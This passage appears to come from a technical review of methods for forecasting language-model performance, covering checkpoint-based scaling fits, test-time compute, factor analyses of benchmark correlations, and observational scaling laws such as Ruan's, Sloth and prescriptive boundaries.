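Checkpoints are useful for forecasting loss even when their learning rates do not match those of finished runs. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, collected training records for 485 published models and used them to fit more than 1,000 scaling laws. In each family, they fitted Hoffmann's formula to the smaller models and predicted the loss of the largest. Including checkpoints gave clearly better predictions than using only the end of each run. Checkpoints from the very beginning of training were the exception, and in some families, including OPT, excluding the first 10 billion tokens reduced the error from above 15 percent to between 4 and 10 percent.

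The best predictions were typically off by about 4 percent. Training the same model again from a different random start can change its loss by almost as much, so a forecast can hardly do better. Choshen and colleagues point out that 4 percent is also about the smallest difference that published experiments treat as worth having. For a developer deciding whether to scale up, though, it is a lot. At Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.97, an error of 4 percent is 0.08, while the refitted formula predicts that ten times the compute would lower the loss by only 0.053. A forecast could meet this standard and still miss the whole benefit of the larger run. (If the errors for both models run in the same direction, the predicted difference between them may be more accurate than either forecast.)

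Random variation also means that many checkpoints from one run can't replace many models. The checkpoints all share the same random start, so if the run happens to go badly, they will all give skewed results in the same way. Choshen's team saw this when adding the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model made their predictions worse. They recommend training at least five models, which can be small, and varying their size rather than repeating one size with several seeds.

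A developer can instead start training the large model and extrapolate from its early checkpoints. This requires no assumption about how size affects loss, but Choshen and colleagues found that a reliable estimate can take up to 30 percent of the full run. By then, the developer has spent much of the money that the forecast was supposed to help it decide whether to spend.

They also took the constants that describe the effect of size from an earlier study and estimated the rest from a single model in the new family. For OLMo, checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model predicted the loss of the 7-billion model to within 1 percent. For OPT, the prediction for the 175-billion model was off by 37 percent when it was based on the 8.7-billion model, and by 15 percent when it was based on the 30-billion one. The effect of size can carry over from one family to another, but a developer would not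 know in advance whether its own recipe was more like OLMo's or OPT's.

A model's own earlier benchmark scores seem to predict its later scores better than a curve fitted to other models does. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to forecast accuracy on 66 tasks, using 144 training runs that covered six model sizes and 24 datasets. Given the accuracy over the first 20 percent of a new run, the network predicted the accuracy over the remaining 80 percent. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves that convert loss into accuracy.

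The researchers gave the logistic curves the true future loss, which favored them, but the curves came from other runs and could not adjust to the new model's early scores, which favored the network. About 90 percent of the improvement came from using a neural network with the model's accuracy history, and about 10 percent from detailed information about its losses. History alone does not guarantee a good forecast, since an older program for extrapolating learning curves of all kinds used the same early scores and did only about as well as the logistic curves.

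When Hu's team applied the logistic curves to two unfamiliar model families, Pythia and OLMo-Hybrid, the errors were about four times as large as on repeats of familiar runs with new seeds. One would expect this from Mayilvahanan's results, but the test can't show that data were responsible, because the new families differed from the runs used to fit the curves in size and architecture as well as data.

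The network forecasts only the later part of a run that has already begun, so a developer cannot use it before training starts to predict how a model ten times larger would score. It may be most useful for choosing between runs. After 20 percent of training, it correctly predicted which of two configurations would finish with the higher score 76.6 percent of the time, compared with 63.7 percent for the logistic curves.

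### When longer training does harm

More training does not improve everything a model does. Xia's team found that the OPT models got worse at predicting some tokens as training went on, even while average perplexity fell. On many of the tokens where the 1.3-billion-parameter model got worse, larger models also got worse at first and then recovered.

A more serious problem can appear when developers tune the model after pre-training. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B pre-trained on 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. After the same kind of instruction tuning, the 3-trillion-token version scored over 2 percent worse on several standard benchmarks. The researchers attribute this to the weights becoming more sensitive to change as pre-training continues, so that tuning disrupts more of what the model has learned.

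A developer would not have foreseen this from pre-training loss. In their review of earlier work, Du and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, citing a study by Tay and colleagues in which models with equal pre-training loss performed differently after fine-tuning. Du's and Xia's results are for models before fine-tuning, while most published scores are for fine-tuned models.

The finding could also affect comparisons between models of different sizes. The Qwen3 base models were all trained on the same amount of text, so the 32-billion-parameter model had only about 1,100 tokens per parameter, far fewer than the smallest model had. If heavy pre-training makes small models harder to tune, the gaps between the chat versions will overstate the benefit of size. Nobody has shown that this happened to Qwen3, and Springer's main example is a single small model, so the result is better evidence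 that heavy pre-training can cause this harm than of how much pre-training it takes.

### More compute for each answer

Evaluators can also test a finished model several times at different levels of answering effort. Because the model stays the same, differences in data, size or training luck cannot explain a change in its score. But the change doesn't measure the effect of training scale either. For example, Qwen3's 32-billion-parameter model gained 50 points on AIME 2024 when it reasoned before answering, and none of that gain came from greater training scale.

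Reasoning longer helps most when a model can work out or check the answer, as in competition mathematics. It helps much less when the answer is an obscure date that the model never learned. Training on more text might teach the model that date, so more training compute and more reasoning compute can improve performance on different questions.

One way to use more compute is to have the model answer many times and take the most common answer. Suppose a test has only yes-no questions and the attempts are independent. On questions the model gets right 60 percent of the time, a vote among 101 attempts is right about 98 percent of the time, but on questions it gets right 40 percent of the time, the vote is right only about 2 percent of the time. If the test has equal numbers of both, the overall score stays at 50 percent despite a hundredfold increase in answering compute. A larger model that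 got every question right 60 percent of the time would score 60 percent with one attempt and about 98 percent with the vote.

Reasoning for longer can also lower accuracy. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) presents tasks on which models did worse the longer they reasoned. In one, the model has to count a few objects in a question padded with irrelevant details. A typical question says that someone has an apple and an orange, adds a probability that they are particular varieties, and asks how many fruits there are. Claude models became more distracted by such details as they reasoned for longer. OpenAI's reasoning models resisted the distractions better but relied too much on familiar ways of framing a problem. The tasks were designed to expose failures, so the results do not show how common the problem is on ordinary benchmarks, and newer models may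 behave differently.

The gain from answering effort also depends on the training recipe. Developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length, so two models with the same training compute may benefit very differently from extra time to answer. If a developer fits a line to its model's scores at rising effort, the slope measures how well that model uses the extra time, not how much its scores would rise with ten times the training compute.

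Answering effort also changes how much a model's score appears to improve with training scale. Suppose scaling up training raises a model's chance of answering each yes-no question correctly from 45 to 55 percent. With one attempt per question, its score rises by 10 points. With a majority vote among 101 attempts, the same training raises its score from about 16 to 84, a gain of almost 70 points.

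## Correlations among benchmark scores across released models

Outsiders rarely see a company's checkpoints, but they can look up benchmark scores for thousands of released models. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even when the subjects have little in common. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 among 17 benchmarks (given as 15 in its description of the method). The median was 0.79 for pairs of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs of different kinds.

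Benchmark scores may correlate because a single general ability contributes to all of them and increases with scale. If so, a developer who made its model bigger could expect gains on every benchmark. The correlations alone can't establish this, since two benchmarks can correlate strongly even if scale affects only one of them. Researchers have therefore tried to work out what the shared ability is and how closely it follows scale.

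### Getting a general factor from correlations

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) calculates the correlations among 12 tests across 591 models. The tests include HellaSwag (common sense), GSM8K (school mathematics) and a combination of MMLU questions on statistics, algebra and econometrics.

| | HellaSwag | GSM8K | MMLU mathematics |
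|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 1 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K | 0.58 | 1 | 0.80 |
| MMLU mathematics | 0.61 | 0.80 | 1 |

Principal component analysis first rescales the scores on each of the three tests to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the total variance is 3. It then finds the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most across models, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. Here the weights are 0.53, 0.59 and 0.60. The variance of this sum, the first principal component, is 2.33, or 78 percent of the total. The second component, which must be uncorrelated with the first, mainly contrasts HellaSwag with the two mathematics tests and accounts for another 16 percent.

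Factor analysis allows for something peculiar to each test, such as odd wording or luck. With one factor g, the rescaled score on test i is

zᵢ = λᵢ·g + eᵢ

The loading λᵢ is the correlation between the test and the factor, and eᵢ is the part of the score that the test doesn't share with the others. If the eᵢ are uncorrelated, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.67 for HellaSwag, 0.87 for GSM8K and 0.92 for MMLU mathematics reproduce the table almost exactly. The average of their squares is 0.68, so the factor accounts for 68 percent of the variance.

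The same three correlations give 78 percent by one method and 68 percent by the other because the principal component also includes some of the variance specific to each test. Percentages from studies that used different methods are therefore not directly comparable. Neither method uses a model's size, data or release date. A high loading means that a test ranks models much as the other tests do, but it does not measure how many points scaling would add.

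### One factor or three

For their full set of 12 tests, Ilić and Gignac took 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. All the correlations between tests were positive, with a mean of 0.73. A general factor accounted for 65.6 percent of the variance, and a weaker second factor covered reading and knowledge. Their original theory, which grouped the tests into four abilities from research on human intelligence, did not fit the data.

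Scores on mental tests given to people also correlate, but more weakly, at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average. Part of the difference comes from test length. A model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, which reduces the noise that weakens correlations. Among the six model tests with 52 questions or fewer, the mean correlation fell to 0.63. The model tests also covered a narrower range of abilities, omitting spatial reasoning, for example.

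Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh also found a single factor in a newer study, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which analyzed 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. The factor accounted for 75 percent of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. They also gave ten models a visual puzzle test (Raven's matrices), and the scores had almost no correlation (0.09) with the models' averages on standard benchmarks. Ten models are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result is a reminder that a general factor is general only across the tests in the analysis.

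In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analyzed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors instead of one. They labeled the factors comprehension, language modeling and reasoning, which accounted for 33, 31 and 17 percent of the variance. Their tasks included direct measures of how well a model predicts text, which the other two studies left out. Tuning a model to follow instructions tends to make it worse at predicting ordinary text, so it isn't surprising that these tasks formed their own group. Instruction tuning correlated at −0.50 with language modeling and +0.44 with reasoning.

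Burnell's team also published each model's score on each factor, in units of roughly one standard deviation. OpenAI's models are useful to compare because they include different sizes of GPT-3 and a tuned version of the largest. The parameter counts come from the study.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Comprehension | Language modeling | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 ada | 2.7 | −2.22 | −0.51 | −0.57 |
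| GPT-3 davinci | 175 | 0.69 | 0.13 | −0.02 |
| InstructGPT davinci-003 | 175 | 1.21 | 0.47 | 3.58 |

The two GPT-3 models were trained on the same number of tokens, so the larger one used about 65 times the compute. It scored 2.9 units higher on comprehension but only about half a unit higher on reasoning. Changing the recipe at the same size then raised reasoning by 3.6 units. Someone who compared only GPT-3 ada with the tuned davinci model would see large gains in both abilities and might attribute both to scale.

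These numbers are rough because the three-factor model fits the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on a common fit index where researchers usually want at least 0.90. The small models may also have scored so low on the reasoning tasks that the reasoning factor did not capture their improvement. Even so, the table gives an example of abilities that correlate across models (0.51 for comprehension and reasoning) but improved by very different amounts with scale within one family.

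### Is the general factor just model size?

A single factor that accounts for most of the differences between models might just measure their size. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the general factor had a correlation of 0.54 with the number of parameters, so a straight-line relation with size explains about 29 percent of its variation.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks. An ordinary factor analysis gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 percent of the variance the tasks share. A curve based on the logarithm of the parameter count explained 47 percent of the variation in that factor. Kearns argues that the factor is largely a proxy for model size, and that an analysis should explicitly include size as an influence on abilities.

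His alternative is the structured capabilities model. It first converts each score y to log[(y − c)/(1 − y)], where c is the score from guessing, so that an S-shaped relation between ability and score becomes a straight line. It then gives model j a level of each ability k that depends partly on its parameter count n:

abilityₖⱼ = wₖ·log nⱼ + uₖⱼ

The weight wₖ describes how strongly the ability goes with size, and uₖⱼ covers everything else about the model. As in ordinary factor analysis, each task score is a weighted sum of the abilities plus an error. Kearns used five abilities and compared versions with and without the size term. These are the results for the converted scores:

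| Measure of fit | Without size | With size | Better value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFI | 0.984 | 0.978 | Higher |
| RMSEA | 0.062 | 0.068 | Lower |
| SRMR | 0.011 | 0.014 | Lower |
| AIC | 222,038 | 218,743 | Lower |
| BIC | 222,703 | 219,439 | Lower |

CFI, RMSEA and SRMR measure how closely a statistical model reproduces the observed correlations, and all three are slightly better when size is left out. AIC and BIC measure how probable the model makes the data, with a penalty for each extra parameter, and both are better when size is included. This is good evidence that size helps explain the scores, but weaker evidence that the general factor is nothing but size.

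Kearns also reports that the dominant factor disappears in the structured model, where the two largest factors account for 41 and 36 percent of the shared variance. He takes this to mean that leaving out size created the illusion of a general factor. But when he converted the scores without including size, the two largest factors accounted for 41 and 37 percent. The conversion therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and adding size made little further difference.

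He also found that the average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, and still 0.48 after he removed what model size could predict from each score. If the tasks correlated only because some models are bigger than others, the correlation should have dropped close to zero. Size alone was also much worse than the principal components at predicting scores on a task left out of the analysis.

Some of the remaining correlation could still reflect scale, since parameter count doesn't measure the amount of training text. It could also reflect better data or more careful tuning. Kearns's data don't include training token counts, so he can't separate these explanations, and he makes no causal claim about any of them.

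### Giving every model the same preparation

Models also differ in how much their training prepared them for a particular test. A model trained on many multiple-choice science questions will score higher on science benchmarks without being better in general. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried to remove this difference by tuning every model on a benchmark's own training questions before testing it. They did this for 61 models of up to about 14 billion parameters on each of 24 benchmarks.

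After the extra tuning, the benchmarks ranked the models much more similarly. Two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order about 75 percent of the time before the tuning and about 87 percent afterward (the paper reports average Kendall correlations of 0.51 and 0.74). The biggest changes were on benchmarks that had looked like outliers. For MRPC, which tests whether models can tell if two sentences mean the same thing, the average correlation with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.73.

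The first principal component's share of the variance rose as well:

| Models | As released | After the same tuning |
|---|---|---|
| All 61 | 69% | 85% |
| Qwen models only | 73% | 93% |

Models with more pre-training compute also tended to score higher on this component, as did models that were better at predicting text. The researchers ranked the models before instruction tuning by their loss on fresh text from Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and arXiv. This ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after tuning (an average Kendall correlation of 0.77).

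One would expect these results if scale raises scores on most benchmarks while differences in preparation scatter them. Removing those differences leaves a pattern closer to a single dimension, which correlates with compute. This is the best evidence here for a shared dimension of scale. A 2026 follow-up, *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, reports a similar improvement in agreement between two mathematics benchmarks. It used reinforcement learning on the test questions and only one example from each benchmark for the initial tuning, so the effect doesn't depend on a large set of training questions.

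But a single dimension does not mean equal gains. Suppose that every score follows

yᵢⱼ = mᵢ + sᵢ·tⱼ

where tⱼ is model j's position on the shared dimension, and mᵢ and sᵢ are constants for benchmark i. If s is 12 for one benchmark and 1 for another, the two have a perfect correlation and one component accounts for all the variance. Moving a model up by one unit of t still adds 12 points on the first benchmark and 1 on the second. A benchmark with an s of −5 would fit the same single component while its scores fell. To find out how much each benchmark gains, a developer has to estimate its slope, which the component's share of the variance does not reveal.

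It is also unclear how much of t is scale. Models given the same practice questions can still differ in their pre-training data, and companies with more compute may have better data too. Restricting the analysis to Qwen only partly helps, because the models come from three generations (Qwen1.5, Qwen2 and Qwen2.5) and so differ in training recipe as well as size. Zhang and colleagues say that the component could be scale, general capability or something else.

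### How the choice of models changes the pattern

The strength of a general factor depends on which models an analyst includes. Epoch AI points out that one of its measures covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. The 2025 models will outscore the 2019 ones on almost any test, which raises the correlations. Another covers only models released since December 2024, a range narrow enough that the models' ranking can differ between benchmarks.

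*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) divided models by release date and repeated the principal component analysis for each period, using MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval (a programming test) and MATH (competition mathematics problems).

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
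| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer thinks that companies were mostly scaling up similar models in 2023, which raised all scores together, and that models trained to reason at length then improved more on some tests than others. This is plausible, and it fits the large effect of reasoning on mathematics scores in Qwen3. But the last period has only four models. With so few, even four uncorrelated benchmarks would give a first component of about 60 percent on average, because four points often line up by chance. The drop to 64 percent is therefore too uncertain to rely on, and Krakauer calls the results provisional.

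Saturation could also explain some of any real decline in these correlations. As the best models approach full marks on a benchmark such as MMLU, the remaining differences between them become small and noisy, so the benchmark's correlations with other tests fall. This could happen even if the models are all still improving together on harder questions.

The correlation between scores on two benchmarks can change sign when more models are included. *BenchScope* (2026) compares scores on MATH with scores on MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories such as murder mysteries. In a subset of 188 models, the correlation was −0.64, so models that did better on one test tended to do worse on the other. Across the full set of 4,576 models, it was +0.50.

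The paper's introduction attributes the reversal to model size, but this is hard to reconcile with the paper's table. After controlling for size, which means removing the part of each score that size predicts, the correlation in the subset was still −0.625. If size were responsible, the correlation should have moved much closer to zero. Something else about the 188 models must matter, either how they came to be in the subset or how their developers trained them.

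Selection alone can produce a reversal this large. If two scores have equal variances, their correlation is

r = (V₊ − V₋)/(V₊ + V₋)

where V₊ is the variance of their sum and V₋ the variance of their difference. For two scores with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.50, V₊ is 3 and V₋ is 1. Now suppose an analyst keeps only models with similar overall results, so that V₊ shrinks to 0.22 while V₋ stays the same. The correlation becomes −0.64. Among models with about the same total, one that does unusually well in mathematics has to do worse on the stories.

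Differences in training could have the same effect without selection. If some developers in the subset tuned their models heavily for mathematics at the expense of reading long texts, while others did the opposite, models with higher scores on one benchmark would tend to have lower scores on the other. An analyst can't tell from the correlations alone whether this or selection is the cause. Either way, one model's response to scale doesn't depend on which other models the analyst includes, so neither correlation reliably shows whether its two scores would rise together.

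### Which safety benchmarks will scale improve?

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used correlations across models to judge AI safety benchmarks. They worried that developers could present ordinary capability gains as safety progress. They calculated a capabilities score for each model from the first principal component of a set of standard benchmarks, and measured how strongly each safety benchmark correlated with it. Many of the correlations were high, and many safety benchmarks also correlated strongly with training compute. They treat a high correlation as a sign that scores on a benchmark will improve as models scale up.

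Correlating scores across released models works well for finding out whether a safety benchmark adds anything to what people already know about those models. If the benchmark ranks them almost exactly as general benchmarks do, a high score is weak evidence that a company has done something special for safety. This conclusion is about existing models and doesn't require knowing why the scores are correlated.

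Predicting that scale will improve a safety score requires more than a correlation across released models. For example, large companies tend to have both the most compute and the most staff working on safety tuning, so their models might lead both on capability and on a test of how often models refuse to help with dangerous requests. The two scores would then be highly correlated even if a bigger model with the same tuning refused no more often than a smaller one. A developer who relied on the correlation might cut back on safety tuning in the belief that scale would increase refusals without it.

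Tuning could also cause the opposite mistake if it lowered the safety scores of some of the most capable models and so hid a benefit of scale. Researchers could check for both mistakes by testing models of several sizes with the same safety tuning, and models of one size with different amounts of it.

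## Scaling laws fitted to released models

Researchers can use correlations among benchmarks to predict one score from others, although these correlations don't show how any one score changes with scale. Researchers fit observational scaling laws, which build on these correlations, to models that companies have already released. This lets them avoid training a series of models of increasing size and use many more models than any one family contains.

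The simplest approach, plotting every released model's score against its training compute, works poorly because models from different families can score very differently with the same compute. In the data that Ruan and colleagues collected, Meta's 66-billion-parameter OPT model and Google's first 2-billion-parameter Gemma model each took about 7 × 10²² operations to train. Gemma scored 42 percent on MMLU and 23 percent on HumanEval, while OPT scored 27 and 1 percent. On HellaSwag, OPT scored higher, with 76 percent to Gemma's 72. Ruan and colleagues therefore added an intermediate step between compute and performance on the task they wanted to predict.

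### From easy benchmarks to a harder task

Principal component analysis of the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks produced three capability measures, which together accounted for about 97 percent of the variance. The first, a weighted average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80 percent. The second put more weight on mathematics and code, and the third mostly on programming.

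Next they related these measures to training compute C, separately in each family f:

S = θ_f·log C + ν_f

Here S is a model's set of three capability measures, θ_f is how much they rise with compute in that family, and ν_f is the family's starting level. In families with a consistent recipe, a straight line explained over 90 percent of the variation in the first measure. The fit was looser for the other two.

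They then fitted one S-shaped curve, shared by all families, from the capability measures to the score on a harder task:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−P)), where P = β·S + α

The last step converts P into an equivalent amount of compute. Within one family, P should rise linearly with log C, so any model's P corresponds to some amount of that family's compute. Ruan's team used Llama 2 as the reference family. A model's Llama 2 equivalent is the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to reach the same P.

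Each capability measure is a weighted sum of benchmark scores, so P can be written directly in terms of those scores. For GSM8K, with a prompt that gets the model to reason in writing, the published law is

P = 5.03·MMLU + 2.04·ARC-Challenge − 0.10·HellaSwag + 0.96·Winogrande + 1.75·TruthfulQA − 2.39·XWinograd + 2.58·HumanEval − 4.77

where each score runs from 0 to 1. (Winogrande and XWinograd ask what a pronoun refers to, the latter in several languages, and TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.) For Llama 2, P = 2.04·log₁₀ C − 5.53, with C in units of 10²¹ operations. These formulas and the published benchmark scores give the following results:

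| Model | Training compute | Predicted GSM8K score | Llama 2 equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 8.4 × 10²² | 16% | 8.0 × 10²² |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 60% | 8.2 × 10²³ |
| BLOOM, 176 billion | 3.9 × 10²³ | 9% | 3.7 × 10²² |
| Phi-2, 2.7 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 69% | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |

BLOOM, a multilingual model, is counted as equivalent to a Llama 2 model trained with about a tenth of BLOOM's compute. Microsoft's Phi-2 is counted as equivalent to one trained with 56 times Phi-2's compute. This probably overstates Phi-2's advantage, because the figure leaves out the compute other models used to write some of its training text.

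### Held-out and preregistered tests

Ruan and colleagues usually tested the method by fitting the curves to the 47 models that used no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model and predicting the scores of the other 30. They began with four BIG-bench tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent. With so many models, the apparent jumps turned out to be steep but smooth curves. Predictions from the capability measures were much more accurate than predictions from compute or model size, even when the models used for fitting did only slightly better than chance. They remained more accurate in seven of eight tests that varied how many models were held out. On an additional task, transcribing words into the phonetic alphabet, the predicted curve had the wrong shape, perhaps because none of the eight benchmarks measures anything similar.

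They also predicted how well GPT-4 and Claude 2 would do as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, using only results from models that scored at least 10 points lower. These predictions were close, but when they held out a larger share of the models on AgentBench, one of the two agent benchmarks, the predictions were somewhat too low.

In May 2024 Ruan's team published its fitted formulas as predictions for future models. By September, it had tested them on 20 new models from eight families, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, which used over 400 times the compute of any model in the usual fitting set. The predictions were accurate for the emergent tasks and reasonable for GSM8K, though somewhat inaccurate there when the models answered without written reasoning. This is good evidence that the team had not simply fitted its curves to quirks of the earlier models, although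 four months is a short time for training recipes to change. The tests also came before companies began releasing models that reason at length, and the team lists heavy use of compute when answering among the conditions it did not study.

### Which part concerns compute

The published formulas take a new model's benchmark scores as inputs. To predict how Llama 3.1 would do on the emergent tasks, Ruan's team first needed the model's scores on MMLU, HellaSwag and the other input benchmarks, which were available only because Meta had already trained it. The successful forecasts therefore show that some scores predict others, but they do not test whether anyone could have predicted the input scores from compute. The team added a clarification about this in July 2024, and it acknowledges that its laws do not apply directly to pre-training decisions.

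For family f, ten times the compute raises P by β·θ_f. Adding other companies' models gives a more precise estimate of β, which relates capabilities to the harder task, but only models in family f provide information about θ_f, which measures how that family's capabilities respond to compute. For Llama 2, the estimate of θ_f comes from three models, all trained on 2 trillion tokens, so it describes the effect of making the model larger while training it on the same amount of text.

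The main assumption is that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into capabilities. If so, two models with the same capability measures should do equally well on a harder task, regardless of their size or training recipe. Researchers can check this using scores alone, and the preregistered tests support it for the tasks they covered. The assumption would fail if a company trained a model specifically for the harder task or for the easy benchmarks.

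A formula can predict scores accurately and still be a poor guide to improving a model. The GSM8K law gives XWinograd a negative weight, so if Phi-2 had scored 20 points higher on XWinograd and the same on everything else, its predicted GSM8K score would have been 58 percent instead of 69. The negative weight isn't evidence that learning to interpret pronouns in other languages makes a model worse at arithmetic, and the law for three-digit subtraction gives XWinograd a large positive weight. The weights describe how released models differ, so Ruan's team goes too far in suggesting that the weights on MMLU and HumanEval show which abilities a developer should improve to help a model benefit more from written reasoning.

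The method is better suited to studying ways of prompting a model. Under the fitted laws, written reasoning raises the GSM8K score from 6 to 17 percent at the compute of the smallest Llama 2 model, and from 17 to 61 percent at the compute of the largest. Taking a majority vote over five attempts adds only about 1 more point at the smallest model's compute and 5 at the largest's. The researchers ran the same models with and without these techniques, so the gain for each model is an experimental result, and only the relationship between gain and capability depends on comparing different models.

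A developer could combine the two kinds of evidence by training a small ladder of models to estimate how its own recipe's capability measures rise with compute, then using the shared curve to convert those measures into a score on the harder task. Predicting that score directly from compute within one family seems less reliable. When Ruan's team tried this with Qwen1.5 and OPT, the forecast for each family was accurate on one task and poor on another.

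### Sharing slopes between families

*Sloth* tries to predict a larger model's scores before anyone trains it. Like Ruan's method, it summarizes the benchmarks with a few underlying skills, but it makes a stronger assumption about families:

skill = a_f + b₁·log N + b₂·log D + b₃·log N·log D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Each family has its own starting level a_f for each skill, but all families share the same slopes. One small model is therefore enough to determine a new family's starting level for each skill, and the slopes from other families give the effect of increasing N and D.

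The researchers tested this on 12 benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. For each test family, they gave the method scores from only the smallest model and predicted the scores of the larger ones. *Sloth* often had lower errors than the alternatives, which included a version of Ruan's method adapted to the same problem. It also matched or beat a version with separate slopes for each benchmark, so tying the benchmarks together through a few skills did not make the predictions worse. On some benchmarks, even a version with one starting level for all families was nearly as accurate.

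This is closer to the developer's problem than predicting one score from others. Once the smallest model's score is known, an error in the larger model's predicted score is mostly an error in the predicted gain. But the method assumes shared slopes, so it can't account for one recipe responding more strongly to scale than another. For a developer with an unusual recipe, it would predict the average response of other companies' recipes.

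In the May 2026 leaderboard study by Hardy and colleagues, size had a much more consistent effect on the general factor than on individual benchmark scores. Sharing slopes therefore seems safer when predicting a broad skill than when predicting any single test score.

Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, keep the shared slopes but treat the families' starting levels as random draws from a bell curve. This lets them give a range for each prediction. They withheld the larger models of several families, such as Qwen2 with 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 70 billion, but kept smaller models from the same families in the data. Nearly all the withheld models' scores fell inside the 95 percent prediction intervals. The intervals were wide for GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MuSR, where scores did not rise consistently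 with size.

The fitted slopes are harder to trust than the intervals, because random starting levels let differences between families' recipes affect the slopes. The data cover 285 models in 170 families, an average of fewer than two per family, and a family with only one model affects the slopes only through comparison with other families.

The estimated effect of training tokens is especially vulnerable to this. Many families use the same number of tokens for every model size (2 trillion for Llama 2 and 15 trillion for Llama 3, for example), so the estimate depends heavily on comparisons between families. Newer families usually have better data as well as more tokens. Cai and colleagues found that mathematical skill rose more with tokens (a coefficient of 0.77) than with parameters (0.43). *Sloth*, which estimates a separate starting level for each family and so relies more on comparisons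 within families, found that reasoning depended mainly on size and only slightly on tokens. The different treatment of families could explain why the results differ, although the two skills are not identical and the data sets are different.

The advice that Cai's team derives from its slopes is another reason for doubt. For a budget of 1.6 × 10²² operations, the recommended model for mathematics has only 180 million parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the most the analysis allows. The refitted version of Hoffmann's formula predicts a loss of about 2.50 for this model, compared with about 2.12 for a model that uses the same compute with 11.5 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter. Mathematical skill need not follow loss exactly, but a developer should want direct evidence before choosing the smaller model. The slopes can predict the results of typical new models well and still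 be wrong about what would happen if a developer changed only the number of tokens.

### Estimating the best attainable score

A base model with a given amount of pre-training compute can have hundreds of tuned versions, many of them poor. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate a boundary that 98 percent of tuned models with that compute should not exceed, rather than the average score. At 10²⁴ operations, the boundary is 83 percent on IFEval (a test of following instructions), 54 percent on the hardest problems in MATH and 56 percent on MMLU-Pro.

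One study estimated a boundary that 98 percent of models with a given amount of compute should score at or below. It assumed that the boundary is an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of compute and fitted it with a method that penalized underestimates much more heavily than overestimates. To test whether the boundary holds over time, the study divided leaderboard models into four periods, the last ending in March 2025, then fitted the curve to one period and checked it on the next. The share of later models at or below the curve differed from 98 percent by an average of 2.2 percentage points. The average difference was 3.6 points for a flat line that ignored compute, so compute improved the predictions only modestly on this measure. The test covered only the range of compute used by the earlier models, so it doesn't show how well the curve predicts larger models.

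The boundary was fairly stable on four of the six benchmarks but kept rising on MATH. In a separate analysis by model size, the estimated boundary for 13-billion-parameter models rose from 3 percent at the start of the data to 94 percent at the end on MATH, and from 15 to 52 percent on MMLU-Pro. Some of the rise could come from training on more tokens, since the analysis fixes only the parameter count, but it still means that a prediction based on size can go out of date quickly. Zhang and colleagues also tested about 2,400 more models, released up to March 2026. Most boundaries from the leaderboard held for these models, and MATH was again the main exception.

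The boundary ignores model families, so its slope does not measure how any one recipe responds to scale. In the invented example with families A, B and C, the best scores at x = 21, 22 and 23 are 30, 45 and 60. Each family gains only 5 points for each tenfold increase in compute, but the boundary rises by 15 because a better family takes the lead each time. A developer can use the boundary to estimate what score the best current methods might achieve with its budget, but an ordinary recipe may fall well short.

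| Method | How it treats families | What it needs for a prediction | Result of its main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | Separate slopes and starting levels | The model's scores on standard benchmarks | More accurate than predicting from compute or size |
| *Sloth* | Separate starting levels, shared slopes | Size, tokens and a smaller sibling's scores | Errors often lower than the alternatives |
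| Cai and colleagues | Random starting levels, shared slopes | Size, tokens and smaller siblings' scores | Nearly all scores inside the 95 percent intervals |
| Zhang and colleagues | No family term | Pre-training compute | Share of models under the boundary off by 2.2 points |

The two methods with shared slopes were tested only on families with at least one smaller model in the data, so the tests give little evidence of how well the methods would predict results for a completely new family.

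### Data, architecture and practice for the test

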